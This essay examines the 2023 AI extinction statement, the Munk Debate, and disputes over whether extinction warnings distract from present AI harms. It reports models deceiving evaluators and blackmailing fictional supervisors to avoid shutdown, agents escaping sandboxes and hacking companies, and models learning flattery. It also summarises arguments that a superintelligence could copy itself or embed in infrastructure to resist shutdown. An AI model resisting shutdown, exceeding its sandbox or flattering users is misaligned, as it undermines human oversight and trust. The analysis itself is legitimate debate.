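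This made Hinton hard to dismiss as an outsider who did not understand the technology. Having just quit his job, he also had less obvious reason to exaggerate than a chief executive. But his fame could not settle the argument, because LeCun had won the same award and disagreed. Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists more to mood than to technical knowledge, and said he was "mildly depressed".

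### One sentence, many signatories

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". The statement's introduction was more than twice as long, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted. In it, the center said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted them to see how many others shared that concern.

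More than 350 people had signed on the day of release, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the heads of the three leading laboratories: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Barto, several professors from Chinese universities, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress. Neither LeCun nor any leader of Meta signed. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and so avoided the false signatures that had appeared on the March letter.

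Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was deliberately short. He wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the exact danger or about what to do, and thought that listing 30 possible measures would have diluted the message. Columbia Journalism Review wrote, less kindly, that the signatories kept it short because they did not necessarily agree on the threat or how to stop it.

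Altman and Yudkowsky both signed the new statement, agreeing that extinction was worth preventing, although no policy could have satisfied them both. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed that the new statement had hardly any more. Worley (2023) noted Yudkowsky's signature with approval in *Statement on AI Risk*. Altman, whose company trained some of the largest models in the world, favoured government licences and an international agency like the one that monitors nuclear energy. Yudkowsky wanted governments to prevent the training of such models, by force if necessary.

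The statement gives no probability or date, so it could be signed both by someone who put the chance of extinction at 2 percent by the end of the century and by someone who expected to die of it within ten years. It still commits its signatories to more than the 2015 letter did, because it uses the word "extinction". Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such fears only in private, and said it disproved the idea that there were just a handful of "doomers". It did, but like the rival lists of worried and sceptical researchers in 2015, it cannot show what share of experts agree, because nobody counts the people who declined to sign.

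### Who controls the technology

On the same day, the philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher and educator Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that a "global priority" should be urgent as well as important, and that avoiding extinction from AI was not urgent enough.

The three authors first argued that a reckless or malicious person using AI could probably do whatever a rogue machine might eventually do, and much sooner. They also argued that the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from people who used it to gather wealth and influence. In their view, the executives who had signed were in the best position to do that again, and the regulations these executives proposed would strengthen their position further. The authors distrusted people who wanted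 to profit from creating a danger and also be trusted to control it.

They also argue that signatories who believe today's systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments. Those who think such systems are still a major scientific advance away should, they argue, give more weight to existing harms that we know how to reduce.

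Lazar and colleagues accept that progress in 2023 may have made it more likely that some future system will wipe out humanity, unlike the *Stochastic Parrots* response, which called the powerful minds imaginary. They want extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it. They disagree with the statement about how urgent the risk is and whom to trust with the solution. They propose institutions that reduce present risks and can respond to new ones, and more influence for critics whom the signatories had overlooked. They also want to ask first whether a majority anywhere wants such systems built at all.

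Their argument about power is strongest against licensing. A large company can afford the lawyers and tests that a licence requires, but a start-up may not. The argument is weaker against the March letter, because a pause on models above GPT-4 would have held back the leader, OpenAI, and given its rivals time to catch up. Critics later argued more forcefully that the executives' warnings were self-interested.

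The dilemma is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky, who had signed, accepted its first half and was already demanding a shutdown. Executives could answer that if one company closed its data centres, its competitors would carry on, but that better explains why they kept building than why they didn't campaign for everyone to stop. Against the second half, Russell had argued for years that people should start work on a distant danger early. The assumption that runaway AI was "a way off yet" has also become less credible, as Ng's guess did.

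Changing who controls AI would not by itself solve the alignment problem, because an elected government could fail at alignment as easily as a billionaire could. It could still matter a great deal, because commercial competition is one reason companies release systems before they understand them. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop. Public control might remove some of that pressure, if governments did not then race one another.

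### How officials read the statement

Less than two weeks later, António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, proposed steps towards global governance of AI and presented them as a response to the warning. He said the scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war". Fisher and Severini object that he treated the statement as the united view of experts, who were in fact deeply divided. Some expected AGI to be entirely good, and others doubted that it would transform society at all.

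Guterres had also changed the claim slightly. The signatories had said that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside nuclear war, which doesn't mean that the two risks are equally large. The Center for AI Safety made the same mistake in the headline of its press release, which described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

Fisher and Severini acknowledge that officials have sensible reasons to defer to people in the industry. Regulation needs the companies' cooperation, and most politicians and voters know little about how AI works. But expertise in today's systems does not automatically extend to machines that nobody has built. The two political scientists argue that forecasts about AGI depend on beliefs that are not really technical, such as whether intelligence requires a biological brain, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether progress keeps accelerating or levels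 off. The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees exponential growth across the whole history of technology, while his critic Theodore Modis sees S-shaped curves that flatten. In 2005 Modis fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent, but in the United States it has since reached about 92 percent.

Fisher and Severini conclude that governments should consult a wider range of people. That seems right for predictions about society, and Hinton's remark about his mood supports it. Their advice applies less to narrower questions that researchers can test, such as whether a model games its objective or resists correction. The 22-word statement mixed the two kinds of question and was too short for a politician to tell which parts rested on evidence.

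### What the companies did

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority; no measures named |
| Signatories | 27,565 by early May, later more than 30,000; nobody from OpenAI at launch | More than 350 on the first day, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
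| Main objection | Exaggerates what AI is (*Stochastic Parrots* authors); asks too little (Yudkowsky) | Present risks are more urgent, and the people who control AI are the greater danger (Lazar and colleagues) |
| Result | No general pause; wide public debate | The head of the United Nations cited it in calling for global governance; signatories promised nothing specific |

In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time". The company may therefore have been doing roughly what the letter asked for a while. But it did not commit to continuing, outsiders could not check, and its competitors kept developing their own models. By September, companies and consumers had only adopted AI faster, according to *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023).

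Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, because competition had trapped executives in a "race to the bottom". In MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023), he said the aim was to make people feel safe expressing such concerns in public, and that the letter had succeeded in this. He said so after no pause had happened, but the interviews from April and May support him, since the signatories told the two MIT researchers then that they did not expect a pause and were signing to be heard.

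Tegmark was less pleased with the companies and with American politicians, who had still passed no meaningful regulation. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023) listed questions for journalists and politicians to ask AI companies. In it, Aguirre complained that the companies admitted a pause might become necessary but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" it would happen; OpenAI had still not given a date for its "at some point".

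## The Munk Debate of June 2023 and the dispute over whether advanced AI would be dangerous

Three weeks after the extinction statement, four scientists debated the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in front of a sold-out hall in Toronto. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023).

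Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. Afterwards the split was 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a win for the sceptics because the side that gains votes wins, even though most voters still supported the motion.

The result is also unreliable. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that the voting system failed at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email, and nobody outside the organisation knows how many did. Those who voted by email may not have been typical of the audience. A note from Munk Debates (2023) says that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but that figure is the net swing, and many more people may have switched in both directions. We can say only that the debate did not produce a large net swing, although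 92 percent had said beforehand that they were open to changing their minds.

### The four arguments

The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed each speaker before the debate. In the transcripts, published in The Hub (2023), the speakers explain their reasoning at more length than their six-minute opening statements allowed.

Bengio argued:

1. The brain is a machine, so people can eventually build smarter ones, perhaps in a few years and perhaps in decades.
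2. Once many people can use such machines, someone will almost certainly give them harmful instructions, out of malice or by mistake.
3. Even well-meaning people find it hard to tell a machine exactly what they want, and almost any goal gives it reason to keep running and to control its surroundings.
4. So advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, and since preparing will take a long time, we should start now.

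Tegmark argued:

1. Intelligence gives power, so people could lose control to machines much smarter than they are.
2. A machine might pursue the wrong goal and wipe us out as a by-product, much as people drive species extinct by clearing rainforest. It might obey an owner who wants to kill. Or competition might force companies, armies and governments to hand their decisions to machines, until nobody needs people or takes orders from them.
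3. Commercial pressure has already made companies drop old precautions, such as keeping powerful systems off the internet and not teaching them to write code.
4. So AI development threatens our existence unless our wisdom in managing it catches up.

LeCun argued:

1. Human-level AI will not appear by accident. Engineers will have to build it step by step, starting with systems less intelligent than people, which they can isolate and turn off.
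2. The urge to dominate comes from evolution in social species, and engineers need not put it into machines.
3. If they cannot make such a machine safe, they will not build it, just as governments gave up on nuclear-powered rockets.
4. Criminals may get powerful AI, but their opponents are more numerous and better funded, and will have better AI.
5. So safety is an engineering problem, like making jet engines reliable.

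Mitchell argued:

1. Today's systems have no desires or agency, and they learn from text without the experience of the world that people have from infancy.
2. They are therefore unlikely to become capable and independent enough to replace us in the near future.
3. Criminals will misuse AI, but society has many layers of protection against a sudden shock.
4. So AI can do real harm, but not on an existential scale.

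Bengio and Tegmark agreed on nearly everything, but LeCun and Mitchell agreed on little except their conclusion. LeCun thought superhuman AI was coming and humans would control it, while Mitchell did not expect it in the foreseeable future. Von Wendt, who supports the motion, suspects that this difference helped the sceptics by making LeCun look like a moderate next to Mitchell.

Von Wendt's summary of the debate first gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10 to 50 percent. Bengio replied that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a research workshop.

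### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

LeCun's favourite example was the orangutan, which is clever but, he said, does not want to dominate anyone, unlike baboons and chimpanzees, which live in hierarchies. He added that the smartest people are not generally the ones who want to lead either. A commenter on Von Wendt's post replied that the smartest species is in charge, even if the smartest people may not be.

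LeCun's point about orangutans, even if entirely right, does not really answer Bengio, who never said that machines would enjoy power. Bengio's third premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for achieving many different goals, and it applies even to a machine with little ambition.

Later tests address this point more directly. In November 2026, TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State, mentioned reports of models that tried to deceive evaluators or blackmail fictional supervisors who were about to shut them down. Nobody had given these models the goal of survival. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September 2026, offers two possible causes. One is the instrumental reasoning he described in Toronto. The other is imitation, because models first learn to copy human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive and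 in control.

If a model resists shutdown mostly because it is replaying stories about threatened robots, developers might fix the problem with different training text. If it resists because it has worked out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, models that plan better should resist more often. Bengio thinks that both may contribute and that the behaviour could become more severe unless developers change how they train models. The tests do not separate the two explanations well, because a scenario about an impending shutdown also reads like the opening of a familiar story.

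LeCun's claim that such behaviour will not appear unless someone designs it in now looks wrong. But blackmail in a staged scenario is weak evidence of a lasting aim to survive, and even weaker evidence of an aim to rule.

Mitchell had warned in 2023 against reading too much into such stories. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, and lied to him. She investigated and found that a person had suggested using the worker and had typed everything in, and that GPT-4 could not access the web. Newer models do act on their own through software, so that objection is out of date. But how much the researchers steered the model is still a fair question about every blackmail test.

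### Can engineers build in safe goals?

Before the debate, LeCun told The Hub that language models like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe", and would remain so if someone could scale them up to human-level intelligence. This did not worry him, because he did not think they could be scaled that far. He expected more controllable systems to replace them within five years. He had a design for such a system, though he said that nobody had built it and "we don't know if it works".

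His optimism about safety therefore depended on a forecast about which technology would dominate. The five years run until mid-2028, but the forecast looks poor so far, because language models still dominate the field and now do much of the reasoning he thought they could not. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that LeCun still said in a Paris lecture in September 2026 that language models were too limited to lead to human-like intelligence. He prefers "world models", which learn an internal picture of their surroundings instead of predicting the next word. If language models do lead to human-like intelligence, his 2023 statement puts him much closer to Bengio than to Mitchell.

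Mitchell gave a different reason for confidence. In the debate she said that a superintelligent machine would be smart enough to understand what we really want. In April 2024 she told El País that she did not believe such a system would fail to care about our values, for example that killing all humans is wrong. However, a machine can understand our values without caring about them, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds. Swindlers, for example, can understand what their victims want without caring about their welfare.

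Language models partly support her view. They can explain human values well, presumably because they learn from human writing, but the models in these tests still broke their instructions. Flattery is a milder case. Bengio explains that developers reward answers that human raters like, and raters often prefer what they want to hear to the truth. Models can therefore learn to maximize approval, much as the boat-racing system maximized points.

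None of this proves that LeCun's engineering problem cannot be solved. Early jet engines failed too, and engineers learned from the failures. But they could learn that way because one bad engine could not wipe out humanity.

### Could people switch it off?

LeCun said that while engineers were still improving a system, they could always "turn it off". Others have made this their main argument. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI were trying to exterminate them and would turn off the computers. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof computer was "don't build one".

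Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to shut it down.
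2. At each checkpoint people have a chance to intervene.
3. So people can prevent the disaster by making the right decisions.

In the fullest version they discuss, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues argue that a superintelligence would want to preserve people because it would depend on them for electricity, chips and data centres, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. Richards and his colleagues argue that this would change only with a fully automated economy, which is a long way off and which people could decide against.

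Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints offer little protection. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, and hack into weapons systems. It could also prepare for a shutdown by copying itself to other computers, or by becoming so integrated into power grids and banks that switching it off would do enormous damage.

Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint, deciding whether to build a system at all, more promising. But it works only if people recognise a dangerous system before they finish it and then cooperate to stop everyone from building it. Developers have trouble recognising the danger early because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and nobody understands well how a model works internally. Cooperation has also been lacking, since no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter asked for. Swoboda and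 colleagues doubt that companies which would not stop then will stop when much more money is at stake.

Their case against the later checkpoints is weaker than it looks because it relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. If superintelligence means outplanning people at everything, then it outplans the person at the off switch by definition. That implies little about the weaker systems that will probably come first, which are the ones LeCun expects to test. Their case about the first checkpoint is stronger, even allowing for Uuk's job at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The argument shows at most that people can stop. Bengio and Tegmark agree with that, but they went to Toronto because they doubted that people would.

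In 2026, models broke out of sandboxes (isolated test environments) and hacked real companies, which provided some evidence on the dispute. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said that the agents were doing what people had asked, that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents were "totally preventable". He may well be right about the cause, but his 2023 argument depended on developers safely containing unfinished systems, and some of the richest laboratories in the world had just failed to do so.

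Blaming human error has another problem, which Swoboda and colleagues raise against a related argument. If every machine failure counts as somebody's carelessness, then it is trivially true that careful people would prevent disaster, and we learn nothing about how to be careful enough. Still, escaping a badly built sandbox is much easier than defeating a determined attempt to switch a system off.

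### Would misuse be enough?

Bengio most wanted the audience to remember the danger of misuse. Mitchell called misuse the only plausible route to catastrophe, although she did not believe in it either. Misuse does not require an AI to go rogue, and Tegmark pointed out that some mass shooters want to kill as many people as possible and that a perfectly obedient AI would help them do it.

LeCun replied that defenders would have better AI, and noted that social media companies already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda. He has since suggested that everyone's personal AI assistant will filter out manipulative messages the way email filters catch spam. This is a good answer for spam, since missing one email in a thousand does little harm, but it is much less reassuring for an engineered virus, since missing even one might do great harm.

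Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers had an AI system for designing medicines generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. Someone would still have to make the substance and spread it, and a weapon that killed thousands, or even millions, would fall far short of causing extinction. Bengio has shown that misuse could be terrible, but neither he nor Tegmark has shown that it could cause human extinction by itself, which the motion would require if misuse were the only danger. On the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, Tim Scarfe and David Foster similarly complained that Tegmark had offered no credible mechanism for extinction.

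Tegmark's scenario of competition is harder to dismiss than it first appears because it requires neither malicious people nor a faulty goal. LeCun's obedient machines would not prevent it, since each could do what its owner told it to while the owners as a group lost control. Mitchell saw no evidence that AI would become independent enough for this. AI agents that act on their own have weakened her reply, but letting a program write software is still very different from letting it run a country.

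### Where the two sides part

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) tested whether arguments like these are clashes of temperament or values, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show whose guests include many AI researchers. The study used language models to break each guest's reasoning about AI into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and to label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value.

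The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists, whether or not they had ever met, and used the models to look for premises that contradicted each other. There were 9,182 pairs of arguments on existential risk, and the conclusions conflicted in 82 percent of them. In the debate over AI's effect on human relationships, the conclusions conflicted in only about 26 percent of pairs, so many apparent opponents were talking about different things.

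The table covers existential risk. A "root" disagreement is one that would remain even if the two speakers settled their other disputes. The rest consists of definitions.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements are over cause and effect or forecasts. The speakers cite many facts but seldom dispute them, and almost no speaker is indifferent to human extinction.

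One of the pairs is LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that controlling superintelligence permanently is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether a world full of good AI systems could recover from a bad one. LeCun argues from the long history of countermeasures catching up with new technology, while Yampolskiy replies that an existential failure allows no second attempt.

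Koçak and colleagues sum up the dispute as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as a product whose makers can decide how it behaves, while pessimists see a process that develops faster than its makers can understand it. Severin Field found two similar clusters when he surveyed AI experts. The distinction fits the Munk Debate well, since LeCun's first premise was that AGI will not just emerge, and Bengio worried that we cannot specify what we want.

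Guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, and the models had to guess at many of the speakers' values because people often leave them unspoken. Two human reviewers approved 196 of 200 extracted chains, but they checked whether the chains represented each speaker accurately, not whether the models' assessments of the disagreements were correct.

Koçak and colleagues hope that research can narrow disputes about cause and effect. It already has in part, since the tests described above bear on whether unwanted goals can appear without anyone designing them. But nobody can run an experiment to test whether humanity would recover from losing control of AI.

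### The speakers in 2026

Bengio has become more worried. In September 2026 he told the news agency AFP that AI needed international treaties like those for nuclear weapons, as reported in The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. He called the destruction of humanity an extreme case, but said an attack that shut down a banking system would be serious enough. The day after the interview, LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build safer AI, received 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. He warned again in November in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

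Tegmark earlier asked for a pause and now asks for a ban on superintelligence. The institute he leads organised the 2025 call to prohibit it.

LeCun says he is not worried "at all" about extinction. According to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026), he worries more that dominant companies will shape regulation to keep out smaller competitors. He has left Meta and now runs AMI Labs, which develops the world models he favours, so he has a commercial interest in language models being a dead end. Bengio has a similar conflict of interest, because his organisation depends on funders who take the danger seriously.

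Mitchell told El País in 2024 that the loss-of-control scenario was "very unlikely and speculative". Later events have weakened her position more than those of the other three debaters in Toronto, because hers relied on AI remaining far below human ability for a long time. People still disagree about how near AGI is, but few would now describe the best systems as she did in 2023.

### What a public event does to an audience

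The Toronto vote could not show how individual listeners changed their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) came closer by matching people's answers before and after an evening event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

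About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose modestly, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, although the median moved from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate, and 6 lowered it.

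| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their answers the most and also gained the most confidence in them. The fall among experts came from just two people. All the groups had started with similar estimates, so the gap between newcomers and experts emerged during the evening.

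People who attend a weeknight event about the risk of human extinction are not typical of the public, and 93 percent of this audience already agreed with the extinction statement when they arrived. Some may have given a higher number afterwards out of politeness. The study had no comparison group, and Soares, whose persuasiveness it measured, was a co-author.

The Harvard evening, built around one advocate, moved listeners towards his view, while the Toronto debate between two evenly matched teams of famous scientists barely changed the vote. The events differed in too many ways to prove that balance made the difference, but newcomers at Harvard did become more confident in their views after hearing mainly one side.

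## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Critics of the extinction statement had mostly argued that the danger was remote and that the wrong people were warning about it. In the summer of 2023 it also became common to argue that talk of extinction itself does harm by drawing attention from people whom AI is already hurting. The journal Nature took this view in a June editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Swoboda and colleagues summarise, the editors thought that doomsday stories encourage countries to race for powerful AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. They also thought such stories let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

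Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates on human extinction an "absurd use of our time and the public's mind space", as Mollman reported in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’* (2023). In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased software, said that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

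Talk of extinction might divert the public's concern from present harms, or it might divert money and researchers, or lawmakers' attention. These are separate claims, and one could be true without the others.

The worry is older than ChatGPT. Ng had complained years earlier about leaders spending on a phantom, and one expert in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom's and Tegmark's books made AGI very easy to talk about, which did not mean that the greatest risk lay there. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards and his colleagues, argues that people and institutions can attend to only so much, and that people take cues from one another about what matters, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing. This is plausible, but it doesn't show which topics lose attention. Talk of extinction might displace celebrity news rather than present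 harms, or it might make people curious about AI's other faults.

### Why not worry about both?

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, raised this question in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). In *Nature and the machines*, he and Matthew Connelly accused the journal *Nature* of failing to consider the consequences of being wrong. They argued that taking a false alarm seriously wastes some time, but dismissing a true one could be fatal, so an influential journal should have very good evidence before it tells people to stop talking. This is a good argument against silence, but it doesn't show how to divide a budget, and the editors' complaint was that the alarm itself did harm.

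In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that worrying about both extinction and present harms doesn't work in practice. They blame longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If someone multiplies even a 1 percent chance of extinction by all the generations that might ever live, the result outweighs any present harm. The calculation also leaves out rights and dignity, because they can't be added up this way. On their view, longtermists cannot treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method.

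This seems right about anyone who really reasons that way, but the calculation gives much the same result without counting future generations. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion living people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which outweighs most present harms on the same arithmetic. That result depends on the 1 percent, and Müller and Spielkamp object that such figures are only personal judgements about something without precedent. So whether talk of extinction is a distraction depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who believed in the 1 percent would hardly call such talk a distraction, while putting the chance at zero would be reason enough to dismiss it, whether or not it distracted anyone.

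### The argument, premise by premise

Few of the critics spelled out how the distraction was supposed to work, so Swoboda and colleagues did it for them:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation. It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks. And it leads politicians to aim their legislation at future AI.
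2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. So it distracts from that harm.

For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear of extinction, and they add that extra investment could also pay for work on present problems.

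They give a similar answer about executives, who had plenty of influence before anyone asked them about extinction. Industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products, so an industry that exaggerated them would be unusual. AI companies also talk about present problems. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images in early 2024, the company's head called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. The answer about legislation is that politicians have kept passing measures against present harms.

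Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise. They argue that attention is not always zero-sum, and that a company that frightened people about the future would probably bring more regulation on itself now. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about loss of control may think this would achieve little.

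Their point about ChatGPT is convincing, since both the investment and the warnings followed its release. But they make the critics' task harder than necessary by presenting an argument that needs all four effects, so that refuting one defeats it. A critic like Buolamwini could drop the claim about hype and keep the one about legislation. Several of their replies also rest on single examples, and one broken image generator is weak evidence of what companies tell governments.

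### The public's concern

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. A fourth group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the topic would vary between the groups that read them.

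Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi realised people might be confusing how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and impact. In June they asked all three questions.

The table shows how ratings changed among people who read the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests, some of which will show an effect by chance.

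| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing it, although the effect was less certain when the researchers used a ten-point scale. Concern about present harms did not reliably fall, and in February one measure of it rose. Only the drop in May looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). It disappeared in the larger June sample. But half of the people in May were British and everyone in June was American, so the June experiment could not rule out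 an effect in Britain.

In June, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is hard to understand if they were picturing the death of everyone on Earth.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" happening at the expense of alertness to present ones. This wording is careful, because over years of news people might tire of warnings or come to think of extinction as the only AI risk worth mentioning, and an experiment done in one sitting would not detect either change.

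In addition, the comparison group read nothing, so the extinction headlines did not replace other news, whereas a newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to leave another story out. Participants could also rate every harm as serious, because rating one highly did not require rating another lower. The first two experiments did include a ranking of the risks, which required participants to place some above others, but the published article concentrates on the ratings.

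Search data cover a longer period. An analysis that Swoboda and colleagues cite compared Google searches before and after the warnings of spring 2023. Searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and Buolamwini rose, while those for Emily Bender fell slightly. Because interest in almost everything related to AI had grown by then, the analysis also used a statistical model to adjust for that growth. After this adjustment, interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat fewer searches for copyright and very slightly fewer for AI ethics, but with more for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

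There may be little public attention to divert. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns built on extinction have not mobilised people for long. Warnings of extinction probably do not make the public care less about bias or lost jobs, at least in the short run and in the United States.

### Money and researchers

People can worry more about extinction without worrying less about present harms, but a foundation cannot spend the same dollar on both alignment and biased software, and most doctoral students write only one thesis. Even if Hoes and Gilardi are entirely right about the public, funding for alignment could still take money from work on present harms, as Buolamwini fears.

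Müller and Spielkamp complain that longtermists and effective altruists, who try to calculate how to do the most good, receive "outsized resources". They cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed to AI safety research. Groups that work on present harms get far less. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two.

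But these grants were larger than the foundation's previous ones. In 2021 it had given the league $570,000 over five years and DAIR $1 million over three. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over what period. The ethics groups had much less money than the safety groups, but they did not lose their funding after the warnings of that spring. Their funding might have grown faster without the warnings, and foundations can take many months to change direction.

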